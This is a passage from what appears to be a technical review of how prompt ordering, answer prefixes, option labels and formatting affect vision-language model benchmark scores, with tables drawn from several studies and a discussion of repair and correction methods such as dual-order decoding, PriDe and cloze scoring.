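Abhinandan and colleagues favour distance as the explanation. In a question-first prompt, the whole image, more than 2,000 tokens on average, comes between the question and the answer. Their resolution test only partly fits this explanation, because the gap between the orders stopped growing after 324 image tokens while the distance kept increasing. Their tests of other arrangements are more informative. The table shows NaturalBench group accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B. Every prompt begins with the system message.

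| Order of the parts | Group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question, image | 27.0% |
| Question, image, image | 28.1% |
| Question, image, question | 35.0% |
| Image, question | 35.1% |
| Question, image, question, image | 35.4% |
| Question, image, question, image, question | 35.2% |
| Image, question, image, question | 37.4% |

In a prompt ordered question, image, question, image, the last question is as far from the answer as the question in an ordinary question-first prompt, because a full image follows each. Yet accuracy is 8.4 points higher. Adding a third question right before the answer brings no further gain. Repeating the image without repeating the question hardly helps either. For this model, a question has to come somewhere after an image, but its distance from the answer seems to matter little. That question also has to be written out. When a short cue replaced the repeated question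 after the image, accuracy reached only 29.2%.

*Replay Before You Reply* contains a similar result for more models. Across 12 test sets, prompts in the order image, question, image scored 0.5 points higher on average than ordinary image-first prompts, even though an image separated the question from the answer. But reversing the ordinary order to question, image lowered the average scores of the Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 models by 2.1 to 6.3 points.

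The causal mask can explain why the two orders give different results, but not why placing the question first usually does worse. The mask stops tokens from attending to later ones, so the question's tokens can use the image only if they come after it. But an image-first prompt limits the image's tokens in the same way, since they can't attend to the question.

Training could explain the asymmetry between the two orders. Developers train most of these models mainly on image-first examples, so the models may learn to combine picture and words in the tokens of the question. The last row of the table gives some support for this. The order image, question, image, question scores 37.4%, against 35.4% for question, image, question, image, which contains the same material without the familiar pairing. Since an extra question at the end did not help the weaker arrangement, the question's closeness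 to the answer doesn't explain the difference. However, the two-point difference is only 38 groups, and the paper gives no significance test for it.

Stronger evidence comes from prompts that repeat the question on both sides of the image. The second question comes after the image and right before the answer, so neither the mask nor distance should limit its use. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this prompt still scored only 19.1% on NaturalBench, compared with 27.7% for the ordinary image-first prompt. *Replay Before You Reply* also found it worse than image-first in all the model families tested. Opening with a question therefore does some harm of its own in these models. The order may be unfamiliar, or the early question may alter the image tokens in a way that makes them less useful. In the second case, its effect on perception is less harmless than Abhinandan and colleagues suggest.

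Experiments with extra training have not shown whether models do worse with the question first because that order is unfamiliar. Gan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on more data with images and text interleaved, then tested it with the image last. The 7-billion-parameter version's scores on eight test sets changed by −4.4 to +2.9 points, far too little to close the gap. This is some evidence against unfamiliarity as the cause, but interleaved documents may contain few questions placed before the picture they ask about. In *Seeing is Understanding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on both orders, which doubled the training time, and some scores improved. But they finished each stage with image-first examples because they meant to use the model in that order, so their experiment did not test whether the question-first deficit disappears.

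They also changed the mask so that image tokens can attend to the question. The image still comes first, so the question can attend to it as well. Training with this mask improved average results over 12 test sets by 6.2% across three language models. Information from the question can evidently help the image tokens when the question stays in its usual place after the image.

Gemma 3 doesn't add clear support for the mask explanation. It has two-way attention within the image and showed no question-first gap, but Gemma-3-27B was also the largest model that Abhinandan and colleagues tested, so they could not tell which property mattered. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) explains that two-way image attention is meant to even out the treatment of patches, which have no natural order in time. It doesn't give an early question access to the image that follows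 it. The exception may also be narrower than it seemed, since *Replay Before You Reply* reports lower question-first averages for Gemma 3 models on its 12 test sets. However, its question-first prompts moved the answer options along with the question, which may have made the order matter more.

A cleaner test would use a model like PaLiGemma, whose mask allows two-way attention across the whole input, including the image, the system prompt and the task text (*From Drop-off to Recovery*, 2026). A question placed before the image could then draw on it, and any remaining gap would point to training or position. For now, distance alone looks like the weakest of the three explanations. The mask and the training order probably work together, but the existing experiments can't show how much each contributes.

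### Repairs that change only the prompt

The simplest repair is to put the image first, which adds no tokens. Evaluators who want to keep an early question can repeat it after the image, which adds about 28 tokens, or 1% of the prompt. A more extensive repair repeats both, in the order image, question, image, question. The model can then process the second copy of the image using information from the question and every patch of the first copy. Abhinandan and colleagues tested both repairs on NaturalBench, again scoring by group.

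| Model | Image first | Question on both sides | Image and question twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.1% | 35.0% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.7% | 19.1% | 27.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 35.5% | 36.5% | 39.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.3% | 12.0% | Accepts one image only |
| Gemma-3-27B | 22.6% | 25.3% | 25.5% |

Repeating the question mostly brings a model back to its image-first level, except for Qwen2.5-VL. On Winoground, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 37.5% with the question repeated, higher than its 31.8% with the image first. On VQAv2's open-ended questions, repeating the question gave 82.1%, compared with 83.4% with the image first.

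Repeating the image as well produced larger gains on Winoground, where Qwen3-VL-8B reached 40.3% and Gemma-3-27B went from 20.8% to 31.8%. The second copy makes the prompt almost twice as long, at 4,706 tokens instead of 2,370 for Qwen3-VL. It also doubles the memory that stores the processed prompt and roughly quadruples the attention computation for reading it. Shuffling the second copy's patches at random left the results about the same, so they don't need to be in any particular order.

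This second repair also works on newer commercial models. In *Replay Before You Reply*, the repair raised the average score over 12 test sets by 1.7 points for GPT-5.4 mini, 1.1 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with image-first prompts. All nine open models in the main comparison also improved, by 0.8 points on average. The 95% confidence intervals excluded zero for nine of these twelve models. Three newer open models gained more, between 1.6 and 4.0 points. Within each family of the nine open models, the average response time changed by at most 0.16 seconds, probably because writing out an answer takes longer than reading the prompt.

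Some of the benefit may come from the extra tokens rather than from a second look at the picture. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image between two copies of the question could improve reasoning scores, in some models by more than a second copy of the real image did. To find out why, they let the answer position draw only on the added block and the cue "Answer:", with no direct access to the original image or question. Even blocks with no content then raised accuracy by up to 40.9 points over a prompt with the cue alone. Almost all of this gain vanished when the block could not draw on the earlier prompt. The model apparently uses the extra tokens as working space to store information about the image and the question. Not every kind of token works, though. Plain white images did almost nothing for Qwen2.5-VL in this test, and Abhinandan and colleagues found that text padding did not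 close the question-first gap.

Written reasoning can also narrow the gap, since the tokens a model writes come after both the image and the question. Gupta and Gandelsman compared the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B with the version trained to reason before answering. On MMStar, the gap between the two orders was 19.0 points for the ordinary version and 7.2 for the reasoning version. On RealWorldQA, it shrank only from 6.1 points to 5.0. The two versions also differ in their training and in how the evaluators read their answers, so reasoning may not account for the whole reduction.

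### Repairs that use the image-first answer

The remaining repairs run the model on more than one prompt. Gupta and Gandelsman's method, test-time training, changes the model's weights for each test question. Let p_IF(a) and p_QF(a) be the probabilities that the model gives to answer a with the image first and with the question first. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

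L = Σₐ p_IF(a) × log [p_IF(a) / p_QF(a)]

The sum runs over the possible answers. At each training step, the software treats p_IF as a fixed target and adjusts the weights to bring p_QF closer to it. Then it recomputes the target with the new weights and repeats. After three to five steps, depending on the model, it records the answers and restores the original weights before the next question. The method never uses the correct answer.

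With InternVL2-8B on MMStar, question-first accuracy rose from 35.5% to 61.5%, and image-first accuracy rose from 61.6% to 62.3%. Across three models and three test sets, question-first gains ranged from 4.1 to 26.1 points. When the loss pulled both answers towards each other, rather than one towards the other, question-first accuracy on MMStar reached only 45.3%, and image-first accuracy fell slightly to 61.3%. Fixing the target at the start instead of recomputing it gave 43.9% after the same five steps. The method requires extra computation. It also needs access to the model's weights, so it can't work through an ordinary commercial interface.

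Gan and colleagues leave the weights alone and combine the two prompts while the model writes. Their dual-order contrastive decoding takes the 16 most probable next tokens from the prompt with the image last, and gives each token v the score

score(v) = (1 − β) × log p_last(v) + β × log p_first(v)

The token with the highest score becomes the next token in both runs. Despite the name, the formula takes a weighted average of the two predictions, whereas earlier contrastive methods subtract one from the other. With β = 0.5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 45.8% to 62.6% on MMStar, compared with 62.4% for the image-first prompt. The older Idefics2 rose from 29.5% to 72.6% on MMBench, slightly below the 75.1% it scored with the image first.

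The method requires two decoding runs instead of one. The paper's example setting for images in the middle of the text is β = 1.0. At that value the first term is zero, so the method picks whichever of 32 candidates ranks highest under the image-first prompt. As expected, its accuracy is then close to that of the image-first prompt.

Zhang applied the same formula to the probabilities of option letters and found no average gain over the image-first prompt, which scored 70.8%. The formula scored 68.0% with β = 0.5 and 70.6% with β = 0.75. Zhang's proposal averages the letter probabilities from two image positions, before the instruction and between the instruction and the question. It scored 71.1% and changed only 2.3% of the image-first decisions, but it needs two passes through the model for a gain of 0.3 points. Averaging all four image positions takes four passes and scored 70.9%, but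 it improved calibration, reducing the typical mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 14.6 points to 11.3.

Zhang's two-position average never uses the prompt with the image last, so it can't help when an application requires that order. Test-time training and dual-order decoding accept such a prompt, but they also need an image-first version of it, and an evaluator who can build that version can usually just run it instead.

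### Whether a repair reveals ability or changes the system

Moving the image to the front or repeating the question does not change the model's weights or add information about the answer, so the better score is evidence of what the model can do.

Repeating the image is a less clear case because it also gives the model twice as many image tokens to compute with, and the blank-image results suggest that the model uses the extra ones. The higher score still reflects what the model can do, but a fair comparison between two models would repeat the image for both or for neither.

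Test-time training produces different weights for every question, so its score measures the model together with the training procedure. It also tells an evaluator little that running the model with the image first would not show with less computation. The training target is the model's own image-first answer, and the repaired question-first accuracy on MMStar, 61.5%, almost equals the 61.6% that the unmodified model gets with the image first. Dual-order decoding also relies on the image-first prompt. A high score from either method shows that the model can be made consistent, but the image-first run had already shown that it could answer the questions.

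For some purposes, an evaluator should not repair the prompt. Abhinandan and colleagues point out that software agents often state the task before attaching a picture. If an application works that way, its users will get the accuracy the model has when the question comes first, and a score from a repaired prompt would overstate the application's performance.

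## Extra tokens: prefixes, padding, separators and option labels

A prompt contains many tokens that add nothing to the question, including filler such as a run of spaces. Caption-style words such as "a photo of a" make the text resemble a model's training data. An answer prefix such as "The answer is:" changes the position at which the model predicts the option letter, and a single space there can change which token represents the letter. Option labels carry no information either, but the model has to repeat one of them exactly to get credit. The effect on scores ranges from less than half a point for filler to a drop to zero for some labels.

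### Filler

Padding had almost no effect on Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on question-first NaturalBench prompts. Abhinandan and colleagues added 5, 40 or 120 padding tokens, and group accuracy was 26.6%, 26.7% and 26.6%, compared with 27.0% without padding. The drop is at most about eight groups out of 1,900, and it was no larger with 120 tokens than with 5.

The group tested whether extra computation before the answer could close the gap with image-first prompts, but the test may be a weak one. The paper says the padding came after the question, which in a question-first prompt could mean before the image. There, the causal mask would prevent the padding tokens from attending to the image. The blank images that helped in the tests by Zhang and colleagues could attend to the whole earlier prompt, so the two results are compatible, and padding after the image might still help some models.

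### Caption prefixes

The habit of writing "a photo of a" comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP is a dual-encoder model. One network turns an image into a vector, another turns a text into a vector, and neither writes any text, although many papers call such models VLMs too. To classify a photograph, an evaluator writes a short text for each class and picks the class whose text vector is closest to the image vector:

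predicted class = the class c with the highest cos(e_image(x), e_text(t(c)))

Here x is the image, e_image and e_text are the image and text encoders, and t is the template that turns the class name "cat" into "a photo of a cat". Radford and colleagues, who built CLIP, found that this template worked better than the class name alone. They attributed this to CLIP's training captions, which were seldom a single word.

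Later researchers supplemented the class names with descriptions written by a language model. In *Waffling around for Performance* (2023), Roth and colleagues introduced WaffleCLIP, which replaces those descriptions with random words and characters, and got similar accuracy. Much of the benefit therefore did not depend on what the descriptions meant.

The meaning of a prefix is also a poor guide to its effect in newer dual-encoder models. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, tested SigLIP 2 on the validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracy for the class name alone, for six of the seven standard templates, and for the average of all seven templates' text vectors.

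| Text for each class | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class name alone | 83.4% |
| "itap of a …" (short for "I took a picture") | 84.5% |
| "a bad photo of the …" | 84.0% |
| "a photo of the large …" | 82.3% |
| "art of the …" | 81.4% |
| "a … in a video game" | 80.0% |
| "a origami …" | 79.9% |
| Average of all seven templates | 85.0% |

The templates tested singly do not include the plain "a photo of a". Five of the seven scored lower than using no template, but averaging all seven gave the highest score in the table. Replacing ImageNet's original class names with a set that OpenAI wrote for CLIP raised accuracy from 81.1% to 83.5% without any template, while the best single template added only about one point.

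The origami template was the worst overall but the best for polecats, with 84% accuracy against 52% for the next best template, even though ImageNet contains no origami polecats. Only 32% of the polecat images are labelled correctly, so the template may have scored well because its predictions matched the labelling errors. When Volkov and colleagues used the correct answers to pick the best template for each class, accuracy rose to 90.0%. That figure is an upper bound, because nobody could choose templates that well in advance, and it is partly due to luck.

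None of this applies directly to models that write answers. A dual encoder compresses the whole text into one vector, so any added word changes the comparison. In a VLM, the words just before the answer matter for a different reason.

### Answer prefixes and the first token

An evaluator who compares the probabilities of the option letters must choose where in the response to compare them. In the cat example, the model was about to write a sentence, and the first position favoured the wrong letter. An answer prefix moves the comparison past the opening words. If z is the prompt and w is the prefix "The answer is:", the evaluator compares p(A | z, w) with p(B | z, w), instead of p(A | z) with p(B | z). A letter is a natural continuation of the prefix, so the letters should receive more of the probability.

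*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways the first token can mislead when a text-only model is given no such prefix. The model may begin with a word that is not a label, as in "I believe the answer is A". Or it may begin with a token that only looks like a label, as in "A possible answer could be C", where a first-token score treats the article "A" as a choice of option A. The paper's remedy is to supply the start of the answer, which is called prefilling.

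Other work on text-only models found that first-token scores often disagree with written answers. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two in instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow requests. The first-token scores matched the written answers poorly, changed more with the prompt format and favoured particular options more strongly. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers were more stable when the prompt changed, except in a Mistral model whose first token usually matched its written answer. For that model, both methods were about equally stable.

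The clearest test on VLMs uses a prefix that, unlike "The answer is:", leads into reasoning rather than an answer letter. In *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, Li, Qiu and Xu (2026) added "Let me think step by step." to the end of multiple-choice prompts and compared the letter probabilities at the next position, before the model had written any reasoning. They say that evaluators widely use these next-position probabilities as a shortcut. On the 4,241 test questions of ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with and without pictures, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 80.8% to 45.5%.

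The model could still answer most questions correctly. When Li and colleagues let it write out its reasoning and then parsed its final choice, accuracy was 75.2%. The parser found no choice in 215 responses (5.1% of the questions). These counted as wrong, so they could account for most of the remaining loss. On the 2,017 questions with a picture, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 45.3% with the shortcut and rose back to 80.6% with written reasoning.

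They also trained a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the model's last hidden state. The table compares the probe with the ordinary letter probabilities for several prompt endings.

| Ending added to the prompt | Accuracy from letter probabilities | Share of answers that were the first option | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 52.3% | 84.3% |
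| "Reasoning:" | 77.2% | 56.2% | 82.6% |
| "Let's solve this step by step." | 52.5% | 86.5% | 80.0% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 49.2% | 90.1% | 79.9% |
| "Let me think step by step." | 45.5% | 94.1% | 78.9% |

The probe's accuracy hardly changes, so the hidden state still contains the information needed to pick the right option. However, the probe was trained on ScienceQA's training questions, and it shows what a classifier can extract, which may differ from what the model uses. The written answers are better evidence of the model's ability because the model produced them unaided.

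With the step-by-step endings, the letter probabilities mostly reflect a preference for the first option. Li and colleagues shuffled the contents of the options five times while leaving the letters in place, and the model still chose the first option 93.5% of the time. It scored 45.8%. Always choosing the first option would have scored 40.0%, since half the questions have only two options. The first option was always labelled A, so the experiment can't separate a preference for the first position from a preference for the letter A.

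Prompts ending with a request for an answer, such as "Answer:", did well when scored by letter probabilities. The effect of the step-by-step ending varied widely across models and test sets. On AI2D, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 54.0 points and the 3-billion-parameter version lost 32.3. On ScienceQA's picture questions, LLaVA-1.5 lost only 3.1. On MMBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 5.8 points and reached 99.1%. That result is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain the gain or report how often the model chose the first option there.

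Even without the added ending, there is a doubt about the method, because the model was evidently not about to write the letter tokens that the software compared, though the prompt asked for nothing else. On the picture questions, all the letters together received a probability of about 1.5 in a billion after "Let me think step by step." That was a fourteenth of their probability under the ordinary prompt, which was therefore only about 2 in 100 million. The correct letter ranked 5,251st on average among all tokens. The ordinary prompt still yielded 80.8% accuracy, so the ranking of the letters can identify the right answer even when their probabilities are very small.

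### How one space changes the token

An option letter can correspond to more than one token. In the text-only model Llama 3.1, "D" without a space is token 35 and "D" with a space before it is token 423. If a prompt ends with "Answer:", an evaluator can add a space to the prompt and read the probability of token 35, or leave the space out and read the probability of token 423. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that both practices are common and compares them on 15 text-only models.

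Treating the space and letter as one token raised accuracy for every model on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 points, and 13 of the 15 were statistically significant. They also changed which model ranked first: Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led when the space and letter were separate tokens (82.3% against 81.9% for Qwen 2.5 72B), but Qwen led when they were one token (83.2% against 82.6%). The largest effect, more than 11 points, was for the same Qwen model on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

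The single token probably does better because these tokenizers normally encode a letter after a colon that way. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote its reasoning first, the gain shrank to 0.5 points and was no longer significant. With numbered options, accuracy was identical either way, because the tokenizer always splits the space from the digit.

In VLMs, a mistake about the leading space can make a capable model look as if it were guessing. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (Frontera Del Valle, 2026) describes five scoring errors from one project. In one, the small model SmolVLM-2B scored 16% to 30% at naming colours, where guessing would give 16.7%. The model was writing " Green", with a leading space and a capital letter, but the software looked up the probability of "green", a different token. For a green square, the model's top three tokens were Green, Red and Blue,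 with Green far ahead.

Numbered options caused another error on SmolVLM and LLaVA-1.5. Both models begin every number with the same space token, so the first token can't distinguish the options. A commercial model returned an empty string on all ten calls because it used up its eight-token limit on hidden reasoning before reaching the answer.

After these errors, Frontera Del Valle adopted a rule that its software must not score first tokens unless the candidate labels together receive at least half the probability on questions with known answers. This rule would have caught the mistakes about spaces. It would probably also have rejected the ordinary prompts of Li and colleagues, which gave 80.8%, so it may discard some usable measurements. A low total probability is a good reason to look at what the model writes.

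### Forty-eight ways to format the options

In November 2025, Rosenthal and colleagues published the largest test of option formats for VLMs. They varied three things:

- the option IDs (A/B/C/D, a/b/c/d, 1/2/3/4 or I/II/III/IV);
- the delimiter (a colon, a dot, a closing bracket or a pair of brackets);
- the separator between options (a line break, a comma or a semicolon).

The 4 × 4 × 3 combinations give 48 formats. The paper tests each format with seven open models on five test sets: A-OKVQA, MMBench, HRBench-4K and V*Bench (both with high-resolution images), and MME-RealWorld-Lite (several real-world domains). It reports a total of 6,807,192 question-level evaluations, but its counts for the five test sets add up to 6,870,192, so two digits were probably swapped.

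Every prompt told the model to reply with only the label and "no bracket, colon, or dot". The software disabled random sampling and let each model write only as many tokens as its longest label needed. The table shows results on A-OKVQA for two of the formats. The test set's standard format uses lowercase letters in double brackets with line breaks. The alternative uses uppercase letters, dots and commas, and all seven models had 100% coverage with it. Dividing accuracy by coverage gives the share of valid answers that were correct.

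| Model | Standard format, accuracy | Standard format, coverage | Standard format, correct among valid answers | Alternative format, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.0% | 100% | 88.0% | 87.3% |
| Phi-4 | 82.6% | 100% | 82.6% | 82.8% |
| Phi-3.5 | 78.7% | 96.2% | 81.8% | 76.9% |
| Gemma-3 | 78.1% | 100% | 78.1% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 44.3% | 54.0% | 82.0% | 83.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.4% | 47.5% | 89.3% | 89.9% |
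| LLaVA-1.5 | 12.3% | 13.9% | 88.6% | 73.8% |

LLaVA-OneVision ranks second from last in the standard format, with 42.4% accuracy, and first in the alternative. More than half of its responses in the standard format contained no valid label, but 89.3% of those with a valid label were correct, almost the same as its accuracy in the alternative format. Qwen2-VL shows the same pattern. Both models could answer most of the questions but often failed to write the answer in the required form, so their standard-format scores understate their knowledge.

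Dividing accuracy by coverage corrects only roughly for invalid answers. LLaVA-1.5 got 88.6% of its valid answers right in the standard format but scored 73.8% when all its answers were valid. The few questions it answered with a bare letter must have been easier than average or otherwise favourable. To measure true accuracy, an evaluator therefore has to rerun the test in a format the model can follow or use a parser that accepts "(a)" as well as "a".

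The brackets probably cause trouble because models copy them. If a model starts its reply with an opening bracket and can output only one token, the letter never appears. Telling models not to use brackets evidently did not prevent this, at least for lowercase letters. With uppercase letters in double brackets and line breaks, LLaVA-OneVision had full coverage and scored 90.7%.

### Numeric labels and the size of the effect

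LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5 had 0% coverage in every format with numeric labels, so their accuracy was also zero. This looks more like a software problem than poor instruction following. The extra space token that Frontera Del Valle found before numbers on LLaVA-1.5 could explain it. If the token limit did not allow for that space, the response would have ended before the digit. Neither paper tests this explanation. The other five models had no trouble with numeric labels on A-OKVQA, where LLaVA-OneVision scored about 90%.

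The zeros account for the study's most striking numbers. Rosenthal and colleagues average each model's accuracy over all 48 formats and report how far particular choices move accuracy from that mean. The figures below are the extremes across all five test sets, in percentage points. Each is an average over the 12 formats that share a label or delimiter, or the 16 that share a separator.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
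|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −59 | +20 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | −48 | +28 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | −18 | +11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | −3 | +3 |
| Gemma-3 | −1 | +1 |

The −59 for Phi-3.5 comes from A-OKVQA, where its mean accuracy was 59.3% and its accuracy with numbers was zero. The zeros also explain the upper end of its range. A quarter of the formats use numbers, so the other three quarters average 79.0%, about 20 points above the mean. Phi-3.5 is therefore fairly steady apart from one severe failure. Gemma-3 was steady without such a failure, which shows that these failures are avoidable, but it was less accurate than Phi-4 and both Qwen models in most formats.

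Some effects of format remain when coverage is high. Rosenthal and colleagues repeated the analysis without the runs in which coverage fell below 75%. The 59-point drop disappeared, but LLaVA-OneVision's scores still ranged from 21 points below its mean to 8 above. Roman numerals are its main weakness. With dots and line breaks on A-OKVQA, it scored 91.1% with uppercase letters and 59.9% with Roman numerals, even though 99.4% of its Roman-numeral answers were valid. It also favoured certain positions when the labels were Roman numerals. A parser can't fix these errors, because the model gave a valid but incorrect label.

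The group estimated the average effect of each choice with a linear mixed model, a regression that gives each pair of model and test set its own baseline. As option labels, numbers lowered accuracy by 10 points compared with lowercase letters, while uppercase letters raised it by 6. Double brackets lowered accuracy by 5 points compared with a single closing bracket. The separator had little effect.

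The regression adds the three effects without modeling interactions between them, so the finding about separators holds only on average. When lowercase labels are in double brackets, LLaVA-OneVision scores 3.8% on A-OKVQA with commas, 11.7% with semicolons and 42.4% with line breaks. In that case, an evaluator who relied on the average and chose a separator carelessly could lose about 39 points.

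Changing the format also affects answers in which a model is confident. The researchers sorted questions by the score each model gave the correct option under the standard format, then compared the top 20%, the middle 60% and the bottom 20%. On V*Bench, changing the format lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by similar amounts in all three groups, while Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell most in the top 20%. Testing a new format only on borderline questions would therefore miss many of the changes.

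Model rankings were unstable on most of the test sets. On A-OKVQA and MME-RealWorld-Lite, no model led consistently across the 48 formats. Qwen2.5-VL always came first on MMBench and V*Bench, but the order below it changed. HRBench-4K had the most stable ranking. The models have 3.8 to 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 to 2025, so the study doesn't show how the largest current models would behave.

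### The text after the label

The description that follows a label can affect accuracy more than the label itself. Frontera Del Valle showed Qwen3-VL-4B four coloured squares and asked which of six colours had been at a given place. Accuracy was 84.4% when the model answered with a colour word and 83.8% when it answered with a number that stood for the word. When the numbers stood for angles on a colour wheel, with a legend to explain them, accuracy fell to 53.8%.

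A second experiment used 200 photographs, with prompts asking which of nine regions contained an object. Random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time. The labels were always the digits 1 to 9, and only the description of the regions changed, from words ("top-left") to pixel coordinates or to coordinates on a scale from 0 to 999.

| Model | Words | Pixels | 0–999 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.5% | 20.0% | 59.5% |
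| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 46.0% | 13.5% | 19.0% |

The two Qwen models tie when the prompt uses words, but each is far ahead of the other under one of the coordinate systems. According to their developers' reports, Qwen2.5-VL learned to use pixel coordinates and Qwen3-VL learned to use a scale from 0 to 1,000. Qwen2.5-VL scored below chance on the 0–999 scale, apparently because it treated the numbers as pixel coordinates. On 53% of the questions, it chose the region that would have been nearest to the object if the numbers had been pixel coordinates.

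Among answers that the software could parse, Google's Gemini (the version available in September 2026) scored 94.5% with positions in words and 11.1 points lower with positions in pixel coordinates. GPT-4o showed no significant loss. Unlike a change from dots to commas, using coordinates requires an extra skill, so the lower scores do measure something real, but not whether the model can see where the object is.

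### Circular evaluation

Evaluators have known for longer that models favour certain positions or letters, and have developed several ways to correct for this. The simplest is circular evaluation, which asks each question several times, moving every option along one place each time. The cat question would appear once with "A. Sleeping" and "B. Eating" and once with "A. Eating" and "B. Sleeping". A model that always answers A gets one of the two right, so it scores 50%, as it would by guessing.

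The method requires one run per option for each question. A-OKVQA has 1,145 questions with four options each, so evaluating it takes 4,580 runs. The method needs no training or access to probabilities, and it works with any number of options.

Rosenthal and colleagues used circular evaluation throughout, but results still differed between their 48 formats. Circular evaluation can't remove these differences because every rotated copy of a question has the same labels and punctuation. It balances the effect of answer position on the score without changing the model's bias towards some positions. With lowercase labels, LLaVA-1.5 still chose some positions much more often than others, and the position it chose most often changed with the format.

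### Three further corrections

The group also tested whether three existing corrections could make up for the choice of format. The first, PriDe, estimates how much probability a model gives each label regardless of the content, using a set of questions with rotated options. It then divides the observed probabilities by this prior:

corrected score of label i = P_observed(label i) / P_prior(label i)

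Suppose a model tends to give A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, regardless of the options' content. If it gives A 0.55 and B 0.45 on the cat question, dividing by the prior values of 0.6 and 0.4 gives corrected scores of 0.92 and 1.13, so PriDe selects B. The prior is valid only for questions with the same number of options as the calibration set.

Position-invariant accuracy, which Tan and colleagues proposed, leaves the answers alone and changes how they count. For M options and N questions, with Cᵢ correct choices of option i out of Prᵢ choices in total, it is

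PIA = (1/M) × Σᵢ (Cᵢ / Prᵢ) × (Cᵢ / N)

The first fraction lowers the score for options that the model chooses too often. The resulting score is not comparable to ordinary accuracy. Under the formula as Rosenthal and colleagues print it, a perfect model would score 25% on four-option questions. Like PriDe, the measure requires a fixed number of options.

The third correction, cloze scoring, removes the labels. The model receives the question without the options, and the software measures how probable each option's text is as an answer, using perplexity. For an answer of n tokens, perplexity is the product of the token probabilities raised to the power −1/n. The exponent adjusts for length, so long options aren't penalized merely for being long. The software selects the option with the lowest perplexity.

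Rosenthal and colleagues ranked the seven models by average accuracy over all 48 formats. They then checked how closely each method reproduced this reference ranking when used with one standard format. The table gives the rank correlations they report, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Method | A-OKVQA | HRBench-4K | V*Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, no correction | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
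| Position-invariant accuracy | 0.32 | 0.86 | Not applicable |
| PriDe | 0.86 | 0.88 | Not applicable |
| Cloze scoring | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

No method gave more than three of the seven models their correct rank on any test set, and the group concludes that none of the methods solves the problem. Counting exact ranks is a harsh test, since two models that swap places both count as errors. By rank correlation, PriDe did much better than the uncorrected prompt on A-OKVQA and somewhat better on HRBench-4K.

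Two of the other correlations appear to be too high. For cloze scoring on V*Bench, the published ranks give a correlation of 0.82, which is lower than the uncorrected prompt's 0.89. For position-invariant accuracy on HRBench-4K, six models' scores fit the formula above, but Qwen2.5-VL's score fits only without the division by M. This puts it first with 39.5%, ahead of the runner-up's 10.7%. If its score were also divided by M, it would be third with about 9.9%, and the correlation would drop from 0.86 to 0.68.

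PriDe probably improved A-OKVQA scores mainly because it compares label probabilities and doesn't need the model to write an answer, rather than because it corrects for favoured letters. It raised LLaVA-OneVision from 42.4% to 91.4% and LLaVA-1.5 from 12.3% to 77.1%, and these are the models that failed to write valid labels. On HRBench-4K, whose standard format uses uppercase letters and dots, PriDe changed five of the seven scores by half a point or less. Plain letter probabilities, without the correction, might have done nearly as well on A-OKVQA, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

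The reference ranking also has a weakness because it includes the zero scores for numeric labels. On A-OKVQA, Phi-3.5 averages 59.3% and ranks below Gemma-3, which averages 78.0%. Without the numeric formats, Phi-3.5 would average 79.0% and rank above Gemma-3. A method that uses probabilities or option texts can therefore disagree with the reference ranking and still correctly identify which model knows more.

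Cloze scoring avoids labels and separators, but it changes the task. The model can't compare the options, and questions like "Which of these…" no longer make sense. On A-OKVQA, LLaVA-OneVision scored 96.6% this way, higher than in any of the 48 formats, while Qwen2.5-VL fell from 87.9% to 74.9%.

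## How many sentences the prompt asks for

The wording of a request to describe a picture affects the score because it influences how much the model writes. If the prompt asks for one sentence about the living-room photograph, a model might write that a cat is asleep near a television. That is correct, but it doesn't show whether the model noticed the football match. If the prompt asks for a detailed description, the same model will probably also mention the match, the furniture and the colour of the walls, and it can get any of these wrong.

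*CUE-Mem* (2026) tests systems that store descriptions of a user's pictures and later answer questions from them. Replacing brief descriptions with detailed ones raised the average score for recalling entities on explicit questions from 56.4 to 71.0, which gives an idea of how much brief descriptions leave out. On explicit questions that the system should have declined to answer, the score fell from 43.7 to 41.1. Some of the gain may have come from the answer options, because pictures used as options also got longer descriptions.

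### Two scores for the same errors

The usual measure of errors in descriptions is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. The software searches a description for 80 kinds of everyday object, using a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person. It then looks for each object in two sources, the labels that annotators attached to the photograph and the captions that people wrote for it. An object that appears in neither counts as a hallucination. CHAIR yields two scores:

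per-object CHAIR = hallucinated objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

per-description CHAIR = descriptions with a hallucinated object / all descriptions

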